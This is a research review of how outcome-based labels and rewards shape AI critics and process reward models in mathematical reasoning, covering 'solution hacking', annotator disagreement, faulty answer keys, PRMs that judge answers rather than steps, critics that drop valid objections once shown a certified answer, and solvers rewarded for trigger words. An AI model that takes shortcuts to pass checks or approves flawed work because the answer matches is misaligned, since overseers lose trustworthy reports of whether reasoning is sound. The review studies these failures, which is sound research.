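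*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures a different problem, "solution hacking", which means reaching an answer by a shortcut such as guessing or numerical search instead of the reasoning that the problem is meant to test. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, including 101 in mathematics. They found solution hacking in 45.9% of the mathematics solutions, 26.5% of those in physics and 33.0% of those in chemistry.

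These percentages don't show how common shortcuts are, because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that an automatic judge had flagged. Only one expert labelled each solution. Also, some shortcuts are valid. One example problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The solver estimates their size from the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tests the odd numbers nearby, and multiplies candidates until one product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer is correct, and a critic looking for the first wrong step would be right to accept the solution.

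Their automatic judge flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to Olympiad problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam. ProcessBench shows a similar rise with difficulty. However, the judge is unreliable on individual solutions. It found 61% of the shortcuts that the experts had identified, and the published rates imply that the experts considered about a third of the solutions it flagged to be clean.

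For frontier models of 2026, human annotators have counted false steps in physics and shortcuts in work that includes mathematics, but neither count gives p for mathematics.

### What counts as an error

The annotators in these projects followed different rules, and the differences are large enough to change the conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues mark the earliest false statement, even if the solver later corrects it or never uses it. They don't count an omitted proof as an error unless the unproved claim is false. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification if it affects the solution's validity, and Guo and colleagues count any logical gap. Mang and colleagues had Gemini check solutions and told it to ignore slips that the solver corrects but report missing checks and unproved generalisations.

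In the physics data, the flaw rate among right answers depends heavily on whether repaired slips and side claims count as errors. The rate is 15.6% counting all 24 errors, 10.4% excluding the 8 in exploratory or repaired passages, and 5.8% also excluding the 7 side claims. If only the two errors that broke the argument count, the rate is 1.3%, and the outcome label would be wrong on 2 of 85 flawed solutions instead of 24 of 107. Yeadon and colleagues present those two cases as illustrations, not as evidence of how common such failures are.

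The rule on missing justification has the opposite effect, because it excludes cases that other annotators would have counted. More than half of the flaws in the taxonomy above are gaps of that kind, and many of them would pass under the physics rules. The rules could therefore explain part of the difference between the low rate in physics and the high rates on competition mathematics, but we can't tell how much from the published figures. An annotator could separate this effect from that of better solvers by applying both sets of rules to the same solutions.

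The 7 errors that left the answer unchanged all count as errors for a critic that has to find the first wrong step, as does the one in the x = −5 solution. Someone who only wants to know whether the argument supports the answer may not care about a corrected slip, so outcome labels would be much less of a problem for them, at least on physics questions like these.

### How far annotators agree

Annotators disagree even when they follow the same rules. Yeadon and colleagues produced two independent sets of labels for the 237 solutions. Physicists labelled 174 of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all of them through a structured debate. For solutions in both sets, the labels matched in 95.6% of cases on whether the answer was right and in 79.3% on whether there was an error. When both labels specified a step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected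 by chance.

The lead author resolved the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and his decisions set the label for 16 of the 24 flawed right-answer solutions. The two sides disagreed about whether there was an error in 20.7% of cases, more than the flaw rate of 15.6%. A somewhat stricter or more lenient judge could have produced a noticeably different count.

In a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step 43% of the time, and on the same or an adjacent step 64% of the time. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning.

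The mathematicians in ProcessBench agreed more often on sound solutions than on flawed ones. On MATH, the first three mathematicians were unanimous on 92% of the solutions eventually labelled sound and 59% of those eventually labelled flawed. On Omni-MATH, the figures were 80% and 48%. These percentages exclude discarded solutions, so agreement across everything the mathematicians read was lower.

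Annotators who know that a solution ends correctly may also read its steps less suspiciously, which would make the published flaw rates too low. Yeadon and colleagues name this possible bias as a limitation of their own labels. Zheng and colleagues gave their experts the reference solutions because the experts, even those with doctoral training, hesitated without them.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a plan that would reduce this bias. Two annotators would read each of 2,400 solutions with the final answer hidden, mark the earliest invalid step and note separately whether the solver legitimately recovered from a mistake. They would then see the answer and judge whether the reasoning leads to it. A third annotator would settle disagreements. The flaw rate could then be calculated both with and without repaired mistakes.

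### Errors in the answer keys

All these counts assume that the final answers were correctly marked right or wrong, which is not always safe. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the key for 14 of the 79 questions they kept. Each question had three solutions, so the original keys could have mislabelled the outcome of up to 42 of the 237 solutions.

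In ProcessBench, by contrast, fewer than 1% of cases had sound reasoning but an answer marked wrong. The gap between 1% and 16% suggests that answer keys become less reliable as questions approach the limits of what their writers can check. On such questions, a developer using the backward correction could no longer set e near 0, where e is the rate at which sound solutions are labelled "flawed".

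An error in the answer key can also make a wrong answer look right. If a solver makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, the outcome label is "correct", and a critic that points out the mistake gets no reward. Yeadon and colleagues note that this can happen naturally wherever a benchmark's reference answer is wrong.

### Whether training on answers makes reasoning sounder

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that solvers trained on final answers learn to reason soundly. If they do, p should fall over time and the problem could shrink without anyone labelling steps. Their theoretical case rests on the single assumption that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

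Let α be the probability that a soundly reasoned attempt earns the reward, β the probability that a flawed one does, and s the share of a solver's attempts at a problem that are sound. The average reward is then sα + (1 − s)β. On average, a sound attempt exceeds this by (1 − s)(α − β), and a flawed one falls short of it by s(α − β). GRPO therefore makes sound reasoning more likely whenever α is greater than β, even though some flawed attempts earn the full reward. The paper acknowledges that this assumption about α and β can fail when a model has learned a false belief that happens to produce right answers, and training would then strengthen the flawed reasoning.

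They tested the claim with a measure called CoT-Pass@K. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also sound. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it that other researchers had trained on final answers. The original model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The difference was smaller on easier problem sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, a set with many physics problems.

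In this study, a model with 8 billion parameters judged each solution several times instead of human annotators, and the researchers inspected by hand some cases where Pass@K was slightly above zero and CoT-Pass@K was zero. They name the reliance on a model as a key limitation. Even a much larger judge can differ from human annotators. In the data from Mang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 45% of the 859 right-answer solutions, and people flagged 35%. A judge with a constant bias could still rank the two solvers correctly, but its results would be misleading if the trained model had learned to write errors that the judge misses. Wen and colleagues say their results could also mean that the solver writes more solutions in which the judge can't find an error.

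The human counts do not settle how training affects the rate of flawed reasoning, because most of them cover solvers at a single point in training. Half of the right answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had flawed reasoning, but nobody had annotated those models' solutions from before reinforcement learning, when the rates could have been higher.

Even in Wen and colleagues' results, the improvement stops early. When they repeated the training, the solver reached the right answer almost every time on most training problems after about 400 steps, but the median share of right answers with sound reasoning was only about 0.7. Groups in which every answer is right produce no update, so training on answers can't correct the remaining flaws. Those flaws may matter less to a solver than to a critic. New solvers trained on solutions that the judge had rejected still did better when those solutions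 came from later in training.

A critic that learns from such a solver's attempts can get worse labels even as the flaw rate falls. Suppose a solver improves from 50% right answers with a flaw rate of 50% to 95% right answers with a flaw rate of 30%. Its reasoning has become sounder, but the mislabelled share of its flawed solutions has risen from 33% to 85%, because it now gives far fewer of the wrong answers that would expose a flaw. To keep the mislabelled share at 33%, the flaw rate would have to fall below 3%.

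## How trained critics and reward models do on flawed solutions with right answers

Given the reward rule, we would expect a critic trained on outcome labels to overlook errors that leave the answer intact, at least when it can tell that the answer is right. One published table, in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), shows how often eleven finished PRMs located the first error in the 521 flawed right-answer solutions in ProcessBench.

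### Two sets of labels on the same base model

Two of these PRMs started from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues trained one on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset in which a step's label depends on whether solutions continued from it reach the right answer. They trained the other on PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset of human step labels. The Math-Shepherd version located the error in 9.6% of the flawed right-answer solutions from MATH, 4.3% from OlympiadBench and 1.2% from Omni-MATH. The PRM800K version located it in 50.0%, 31.7% and 28.2%, respectively. Over all 521 solutions, the Math-Shepherd version located 19 errors and the PRM800K version located 174.

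Much of this difference has nothing to do with right answers, because the Math-Shepherd version also misses most errors in solutions with wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues give each PRM's accuracy on all flawed solutions, and subtracting the right-answer cases leaves its accuracy on the wrong-answer ones:

| Problem set | Math-Shepherd labels, right answer | Math-Shepherd labels, wrong answer | PRM800K labels, right answer | PRM800K labels, wrong answer |
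|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.6% | 20.6% | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.3% | 8.4% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 1.2% | 5.4% | 28.2% | 30.6% |

The PRM trained on human labels finds errors at similar rates whether the final answer is right or wrong. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd finds them about half as often when the answer is right on MATH and OlympiadBench, and about a fifth as often on Omni-MATH. It found 19 errors in the right-answer solutions from these three sets, but would have found about 47 at the rates it achieved on wrong-answer solutions. The PRM trained on human labels found 171, compared with about 184 by the same calculation.

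Labels derived from answers should produce this pattern, but the two training sets differ in more than their labels. Math-Shepherd has about 440,000 samples and PRM800K about 264,000, they contain different solutions, and PRM800K's human labels cover only MATH problems. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd is also more lenient in general. It accepts 94% to 97% of the sound solutions in these three sets, while the PRM800K version accepts 86% to 90%. The tester chooses the score below which a step counts as wrong, and a stricter cut-off would have caught more errors but also rejected more sound solutions. General leniency does not easily explain why the gap between solutions with right and wrong answers is so much wider for one PRM than for the other.

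The original Math-Shepherd PRM, built on a Mistral model, has almost no such gap. It found 72 errors in the right-answer solutions from the three harder sets, and would have found 79 at the rates it achieves on wrong-answer solutions. One possible reason is that Qwen2.5-Math is much better at mathematics, so it can more often tell when an answer is right, and the labels reward ignoring flaws in those solutions, but two models are too few to establish this.

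The seven PRMs from other research groups located between 52 and 112 of the 521 errors. On the three harder sets, each found 7% to 27% fewer errors in right-answer solutions than its detection rates on wrong-answer solutions would predict. So their main problem is that they miss most errors, whether the final answer is right or wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' published averages for these cases are unreliable because they weight the four sets equally, and GSM8K has only 7 flawed solutions with right answers. A single GSM8K solution therefore moves a PRM's average by 3.6 points. Skywork-PRM-7B has a higher average than EurusPRM-Stage1 (27.8% against 23.5%) but located fewer errors (86 against 110).

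### Signs of answer checking

If a process reward model (PRM) bases its scores mainly on the answer, its lowest score should often fall on the step that states the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this on solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and found that the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions for EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B. Developers usually score a solution by the product or the minimum of its step scores, so the lowest step score largely determines the result. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these PRMs have shifted from scoring the process to scoring the outcome.

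The finding is suggestive, but a solution's first error can be in its last step, in which case a low score there is correct. The two EurusPRM models also located more of the 521 errors than any other outside PRM. A low score on the final step is therefore a poor indicator of how many flaws a PRM misses.

Developers may not notice that a PRM checks answers, because checking answers helps it pass a common test. In best-of-N selection, a solver writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and a program checks the answer of the highest-scoring one. Suppose the PRM must choose between the x = −5 solution and one with a wrong answer and a subtle error that the PRM misses. If the PRM catches the sign error in the x = −5 solution, it picks the other solution and fails the test. It might have passed if it had missed the sign error too.

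When picking one of eight solutions per problem, the Math-Shepherd version chose one with the right answer 64.3% of the time on average across seven problem sets, and the PRM800K version did so 64.9% of the time. The test barely distinguishes the two PRMs, although one located 19 of the 521 errors and the other located 174. Taking the most common of the eight answers did better than either, at 66.2%. The test is likely to be most misleading on hard problems, because annotators found that a larger share of this solver's right-answer solutions were flawed as difficulty rose.

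### What an F1 score hides

ProcessBench tests the steps directly, but papers usually summarise the result as an F1 score. Let E be the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the correct first wrong step, and S the share of sound solutions that it accepts. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ES / (E + S).

A critic that accepts every solution has E = 0 and therefore an F1 of 0, which reveals its leniency. But F1 can't show whether a critic is lenient only towards flawed solutions with right answers, because E combines these with flawed solutions that have wrong answers.

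A critic that found every error in solutions with wrong answers but accepted every solution with a right answer would locate 500 of the 594 errors on MATH, giving it an E of 84.2%, an S of 100% and an F1 of 91.4%. Its F1 would be 98.3% on GSM8K, 86.1% on OlympiadBench and 79.4% on Omni-MATH, for an average of 88.8% across the four. It would therefore outscore OpenAI's o1-mini, the best general-purpose model that Zhang and colleagues tested, which averaged 87.9%, despite missing all 521 flaws in solutions with right answers.

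Two critics with similar scores can make opposite mistakes. On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o has an F1 of 51.4% and the PRM trained on PRM800K has 50.7%. GPT-4o locates more errors (45.8% against 35.7%) but accepts only 58.4% of the sound solutions, while the PRM accepts 87.3%.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, call a critic under-critical when it accepts a flawed solution and over-critical when it rejects a sound one. A critic can also recognise that a solution is flawed but name the wrong step, which lowers E as well.

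General-purpose models are often far too lenient when simply prompted to check solutions. With a standard prompt, Qwen3-1.7B located 14.5% of the errors in ProcessBench's MATH set and accepted 84.2% of the sound solutions. When the prompt asked it to be more critical, it located 18.0% of the errors but accepted only 58.4% of the sound solutions. The larger Qwen3-8B, allowed to reason at length, located only 12.8% of the errors in Hard2Verify, a set of solutions to recent Olympiad and Putnam problems, while accepting 94.0% of the sound solutions. A trained critic's leniency is therefore weak evidence about its training labels, since the base model may already have been lenient.

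Zhou and colleagues also adjusted a model's strictness without training it. They calculated the average difference between its internal activations just before it rejected a faulty step and just before it accepted one, then added that difference to its activations at the paragraph breaks of new critiques. At the best setting, this reduced Qwen3-8B's under-critical mistakes on MATH by 33.3%. A similar adjustment towards leniency reduced its over-critical mistakes by 56.5%. When applied to every solution, each adjustment reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other.

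Zhou and colleagues' improved method, VerifySteer, predicts whether a solution is sound and makes the model stricter or more lenient accordingly. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 69.9% to 72.3%. They trained the predictor on solutions with step labels. If the predictor's output still depends partly on whether the answer is right, VerifySteer will make the model more lenient towards flawed solutions with right answers, and the overall F1 could still rise.

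Outcome labels also push a critic to be stricter on solutions with wrong answers and more lenient on solutions with right ones, so it can become stricter on average while missing more of the flaws in right-answer solutions.

### Critics trained by reinforcement learning on answer correctness

Three systems from 2025 train a critic with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correctly judging whether the final answer is right. All three critics became better at finding wrong steps. None of the papers gives a separate figure in its main results for flawed solutions with right answers.

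*RL Tango* alternately trains a solver and a critic, which it calls a verifier. The verifier judges each step and then the whole solution. It gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the whole solution matches the outcome label, plus 0.8 times a format score. With perfect formatting, it gets 1.8 for calling the x = −5 solution correct and 0.8 for calling it incorrect.

The reward for judging individual steps depends only on the format of the judgements. The verifier could mark step 2 as wrong, call the solution correct anyway and still earn 1.8. It can therefore report flaws without losing reward, but nothing in the reward encourages it to.

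Early in training, most of the solver's answers were wrong, and the verifier collapsed into calling every solution incorrect. The researchers prevented this by dividing solutions into right-answer and wrong-answer groups and weighting each solution by the inverse square root of its group's size. The same weighting would help later, when most answers are right. At 90% right answers, right-answer solutions would carry 75% of the total weight, which is below the 84% break-even point for a flaw rate of 18.8%. Like balancing the data, this weighting preserves the incentive to report flaws only while the critic cannot tell whether the answer is right.

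The finished verifier, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, has an average F1 of 43.9% on ProcessBench. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 32.6% with prompting alone. The paper claims the best result among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but its comparison omits the 7-billion-parameter PRM800K version from Zhang and colleagues, which scores 56.5%.

The paper also tests step judgements on an artificial task in which the solver joins the last letters of a list of words, one word per step. The verifier, trained only on final answers, became better at judging steps. But in this task a wrong letter almost always ends up in the answer, so flawed solutions should very rarely reach the right answer, and the outcome labels nearly always match whether the reasoning is correct.

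In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a single 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems and criticise its own steps. After each step, the model writes a short critique and a score of 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). The critique reward is a verdict-agreement reward for the score given to the final answer, and it affects only the text of the critiques.

Xu and colleagues argue that this reward also improves the earlier critiques, because the model loses reward when false judgements lead it to a wrong final score. On a flawed solution with the right answer, the same process can penalise accurate judgements. If the model gives both step 2 of the x = −5 solution and the final answer a 0, training makes both scores less likely. It earns the full reward if it gives step 2 a 0 but the final answer a 1.

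The critique reward made the model stricter. Compared with a version trained without it, the model marked 57.3% of faulty steps as wrong, up from 31.6%, and accepted 85.1% of sound steps, down from 93.9%. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the steps for this test. On one of the five problem sets, Xu and colleagues compared its labels with those from Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% of the steps as wrong and Claude marked 10.1%, but the critic's F1 was almost the same with either set of labels.

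In one example, the critic caught an error in a solution with the right answer. The problem asks for the probability that a lottery player has won the grand prize, given that she has won some prize. Partway through, the solver suggests an invalid shortcut, drops it, and reaches the correct answer of 1/115. The critic gave the shortcut a 0 and was not penalised, because the reward depends only on the score for the final answer. The example shows that such training does not make a critic miss every flaw of this kind, although the solver had already doubted the shortcut in the same step.

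### RefCritic's results without step labels

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) present the strongest evidence against the prediction in *RefCritic*. They trained critics from two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, without step labels. On ProcessBench, the first model's average F1 rose from 49.7% to 68.0%, and the second's rose from 68.8% to 77.1%.

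Training began with about 10,000 critiques written by a stronger model. Tang and colleagues kept only critiques whose verdict matched the outcome label, which discards accurate criticism of flawed solutions with right answers. After this stage, the Qwen critic judged 80.6% of solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME correctly, up from 51.8%. But after revising its work, the solver reached only 15.0% accuracy, compared with 14.5% with the untrained critic. Tang and colleagues found that the critics often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning.

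They then used reinforcement learning, at first with a plain verdict-agreement reward for 600 steps. For another 300 steps they added a refinement reward, which depends on whether the critique helps the solver. The solver reads the critique and writes eight revised solutions, and the critic earns the share of them that reach the right answer. It receives this extra reward only if the original answer was wrong and the critic said so. With both rewards at equal weight, the totals are:

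| Solution | Reward for flagging an error | Reward for accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 1 + share of revisions with the right answer | 0 |
| Right answer, flawed | 0 | 1 |
| Right answer, sound | 0 | 1 |

Therefore, even with the refinement reward, a critique that identifies the sign error in the x = −5 solution still earns 0, whether or not the solver would have used it to correct step 2.

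The refinement reward can still help indirectly. Unlike a reward for verdict agreement alone, it gives more credit to critiques that lead the solver to the right answer, and these are more likely to identify the real error. A critic that learns to locate errors this way could also apply the skill to flawed solutions with right answers. Tang and colleagues compared training with and without the refinement reward on how well solvers revised their work and on the accuracy of majority votes after the critic filtered the solutions. They did not make the comparison on ProcessBench, so the reward's contribution to the ProcessBench scores is unknown.

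Two other choices may have limited the damage from outcome labels. The training data included at most one right-answer and one wrong-answer solution per problem, so a solution with a visible flaw usually had a wrong answer. The prompt also told the critic not to solve the problem, which may have led it to compare answers less and read the steps more.

Tang and colleagues say that RefCritic outperforms critics trained on step labels. In their tests, it beats DeepCritic, a smaller critic from Yang and colleagues, which scores 65.6%. But their table gives Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM that Zhang and colleagues released, a score of 56.5%, which belongs to the PRM800K version. Zhang and colleagues report 73.5% for the released PRM, and Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) got 73.0% when they retested it in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. With the corrected score, the Qwen version of RefCritic scores lower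 than this PRM, which is trained on step labels and half its size, and only the DeepSeek version scores higher.

RefCritic's scores are good evidence that a reward based on answers can teach a critic to locate errors in general. They don't show that RefCritic locates errors in solutions with right answers, because a critic that missed all of those errors could still score 88.8%, and both versions of RefCritic score lower than that. Both also score below the corresponding figure on each of the four problem sets.

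## Experiments that change the answer signal, the labels or the reward

Comparing finished critics can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the critics also differ in base model and training data. Controlled experiments come closer by changing only one thing. Researchers have changed what a critic knows about the final answer, deliberately corrupted training labels, and altered the reward for catching an error.

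### Telling the critic the right answer

The reward derivation predicts that outcome labels teach a critic to judge a solution by its answer whenever it can. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether critics already do this. They had eight language models look for the first false step in the 237 physics solutions, once without the reference answer and once with it. The second prompt described the reference answer as known to be correct and warned that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. The solutions, the critics and the definition of an error stayed the same.

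When the critics had the answer, they flagged roughly 95% of the wrong-answer solutions, up 29.9 percentage points from roughly 65%. On the 24 flawed right-answer solutions, flagging fell by 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the critics may not have become worse at catching these errors. But the answer clearly helped far more on wrong-answer solutions. The two effects differed by 38.2 points (interval 25.6 to 50.6), and the difference had the same sign for all eight critics.

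An overall score hides this difference. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a critic flags and the share of sound ones that it accepts. It rose from 63.7% to 79.6% when the critics had the answer. A rule that ignored the steps and flagged a solution only when its answer differed from the reference would score 88.8%, above the critics' average. It would flag 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and accept all 130 sound ones, but it would miss all 24 flawed solutions with the right answer.

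The critics improved less at finding the error. With the answer, they correctly identified the first wrong step in 37.9% of flawed solutions, up from 26.1% without it. They also placed more of their flags after the true first error. On only the solutions with the right answer, balanced accuracy barely changed (58.6% to 59.7%), because the critics accepted more of both the sound and the flawed solutions.

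In another version, each critic gave a verdict before learning the answer and could revise that verdict afterwards. After seeing the answer, the critics flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had accepted, but only 18.0% of the flawed right-answer solutions they had accepted. They also withdrew some accurate objections. The share of their flags on flawed right-answer solutions that they withdrew was 18.9 percentage points higher than for critics that reconsidered without seeing the answer.

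### Swapping the certified answer

These results compare different solutions, and most of the errors in the solutions with right answers were minor. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second test with seven of the critics, keeping each solution fixed and changing only the answer that the prompt certified as correct.

For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the prompt presented the solution's own answer as correct. The critics' flagging rate was 65.9 points lower than when the prompt gave the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when it gave no answer. In 177 cases, a critic given no answer had correctly identified the step with the error. The critics accepted only 2 of these solutions when the prompt gave the true answer, but they accepted 98 when it presented the wrong answer as correct, dropping their objection more than half the time.

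The reverse swap used 50 sound solutions and certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 165 of the 199 new flags, the critics blamed a step before the conclusion, so they were mostly finding fault with sound reasoning.

Stronger critics were no less susceptible to being misled by a wrong answer in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of the wrong-answer solutions when the prompt included no answer, but only 26.8% when it presented the solution's wrong answer as correct. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 83.3% and 19.2%.

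Yeadon and colleagues trained no models, so their results can't show that outcome labels cause this behaviour. Some reliance on a trusted answer is also reasonable, because in this dataset learning that the answer is right lowers the chance of an error from 45% to 16%. The experiments do show that current critics use the answer as a shortcut. A critic that already does this needs no new skill to benefit from outcome labels. During training, however, a critic usually has to work out the answer for itself, which gives it a weaker signal on problems it can't solve.

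### Random errors in step labels

Step labels contain mistakes too. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much random mistakes matter by flipping some of the human step labels in PRM800K and training models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on the result. They varied the share of solutions affected and the chance of a flip at each step. PRMs that only score steps were highly sensitive to the flips, while models that write a critique of each step before judging it were more robust.

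The filtering of the critique-writing models' training data may explain part of this. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the training critiques, and the researchers kept only those whose verdicts matched the step labels. If they applied this filter to the flipped labels, it would have removed many of the bad examples, because a capable model's verdicts seldom match randomly flipped labels. Lee and colleagues point to another possibility, that random label noise can keep a model from overfitting.

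A similar filter does harm when it relies on outcome labels, as in the first stage of RefCritic's training, because it discards accurate criticism of flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

The test also limits what we can conclude about critics from this result. Lee and colleagues measured how well each model's overall verdict matched the correctness of the final answer on GSM8K, where right answers seldom rest on flawed reasoning. A model could therefore have become lenient towards flawed solutions with right answers without scoring much worse. Even before the flips, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K were wrong, by Gupta and Joshi's estimate.

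### Flipping 40% of a solver's rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a solver can learn from very noisy rewards. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths questions and reversed the reward for every attempt at a randomly chosen share of them. With rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for accurate rewards. Training collapsed when rewards were reversed on 50% of the questions.

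El Mansouri and colleagues' formula for random flips would predict a threshold at 50%, where the expected update loses all its strength. At 40%, the update keeps a fraction 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 of its strength. Rad, Filom and colleagues develop a theory of how noise affects learning in *Rate or Fate?*. As Gupta and Joshi summarise it, noise slows learning while this fraction is positive and reverses learning when it is negative.

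On ProcessBench's MATH set, outcome labels would mislabel 94 of 1,000 solutions, or 9.4%, a much lower error rate than in the experiment with 40% flips. But in that experiment, about 60% of the rewards were right on every kind of question, so the accurate rewards outweighed the inaccurate ones. Outcome labels are always wrong on flawed solutions with right answers, and more training data of the same kind would only repeat the error.

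Even among solvers, not every model has this tolerance. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips in the same study. Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, and its accuracy peaked at 70.2% before declining. A large gain on these problems is therefore weak evidence that the solver learned from the accuracy of the reward.

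Some Qwen models may also have already seen common test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes training a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on arithmetic problems chosen to avoid this. The model improved steadily with accurate rewards, but little or not at all with random or incorrect ones. When the researchers inverted the reward, performance quickly collapsed. Outcome labels also invert a critic's reward, but only on solutions that contain an error and still reach the right answer.

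### Errors that follow a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) directly compared random reward errors with consistent ones. The solvers worked out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. The researchers changed only which responses received the wrong reward, and kept the solvers, the task and the training method fixed.

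| Error in the reward | Effect on the solver |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
| No reward for right answers in a common format | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
| Reward for wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls below the level reached with accurate rewards |
| Reward for any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls below the level reached with accurate rewards |
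| Reward for any response containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 64.3% with the trigger word "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with accurate rewards. The two words gave different results because the solver mostly kept its ordinary, correct working when it used "Certainly", but with "python" it wrote code and then gave an arbitrary number as the result.

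Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under accurate rewards, of responses that contain the trigger. A common trigger with a negative average leads to collapse, because training reinforces behaviour that goes with wrong answers. If the average is positive, accuracy tends to stall, because there is little left to learn from once nearly every response earns full reward. Rare triggers with negative averages usually fade.

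The error rate at the start of training poorly predicted how good the trained solvers were. When the program accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it initially made fewer mistakes than when it accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse solvers, especially for OLMo3-7B.

For a critic trained on outcome labels, the habit of accepting right answers and flagging wrong ones is the equivalent of a trigger. A critic with this habit would choose correctly between flagging and accepting on 906 of the 1,000 MATH solutions in ProcessBench, so the habit's conditional advantage is probably positive there. The answer-swap results suggest that the habit is also common from the start. By analogy, we expect the critic to improve for a while and then stall, still missing some errors, including flaws in solutions with right answers. That would be compatible with the overall gains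 in *RL Tango* and *RefCritic*.

The analogy is limited because a solver can put "Certainly" in every response, but a critic can't choose to receive more solutions with right answers. Gupta and Joshi find that consistent errors tied to particular inputs tend to reduce accuracy gradually or by a limited amount. They cite an experiment by Zhu and Kang in which replacing all the reference answers with a model's wrong answers lowered a solver's accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 9 points, a much smaller loss than the collapse with "python". Even if a critic's overall loss of accuracy is limited, it could still miss most of the errors in solutions with right answers.

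Egashira and colleagues also tried alternating the faulty rewards with accurate ones. Using accurate rewards in one training step out of ten fixed most of the stalled runs, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. The solvers usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. A critic can't compromise in this way, because it can't both flag and accept the same solution. If one update in ten used step labels and the other nine used outcome labels, the rewards on flawed right-answer solutions would still favour acceptance by nine to one.

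### Paying more for caught errors

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) kept the labels fixed and changed the critic's reward. The critic uses supporting documents to judge each sentence of an answer to a search-engine question. Human annotators labelled whether each sentence was faithful to the documents and whether it was factually correct. The two labels can differ when a document is misleading or out of date. Of 93,322 sentences, 86.9% were correct.

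The researchers first taught a model with 32 billion parameters to imitate written judgements. They then continued its training with reinforcement learning under three different rewards:

- a reward for correctly judging whether the sentence was true
- the same reward, plus half as much for correctly judging faithfulness
- both of these, plus a bonus for catching incorrect sentences and a penalty for missing them.

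Only the critic with the bonus and penalty consistently beat the model it started from. Its F1 for incorrect sentences rose during training, while the F1 of the other two fell. The final improvement was small, from 33.8% to 34.5%. The researchers did not test the bonus and penalty without the faithfulness reward, so the effect of those two alone is unknown.

A critic can therefore get worse at finding errors even when people have labelled every sentence. Under a plain verdict-agreement reward, flagging a sentence raises the expected reward only if, given what the critic has worked out, the sentence is more likely than not to be incorrect. When 87% of sentences are correct, many justified suspicions fall below that threshold.

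With a bonus b for each caught error and a penalty m for each missed one, the average reward is π(1 + b) for flagging and 1 − π − πm for accepting. Flagging then pays when

π > 1 / (2 + b + m).

With b and m both equal to 1, for example, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. The critic then reports more possible errors, and the F1 for incorrect sentences can rise even if its judgement is no better.

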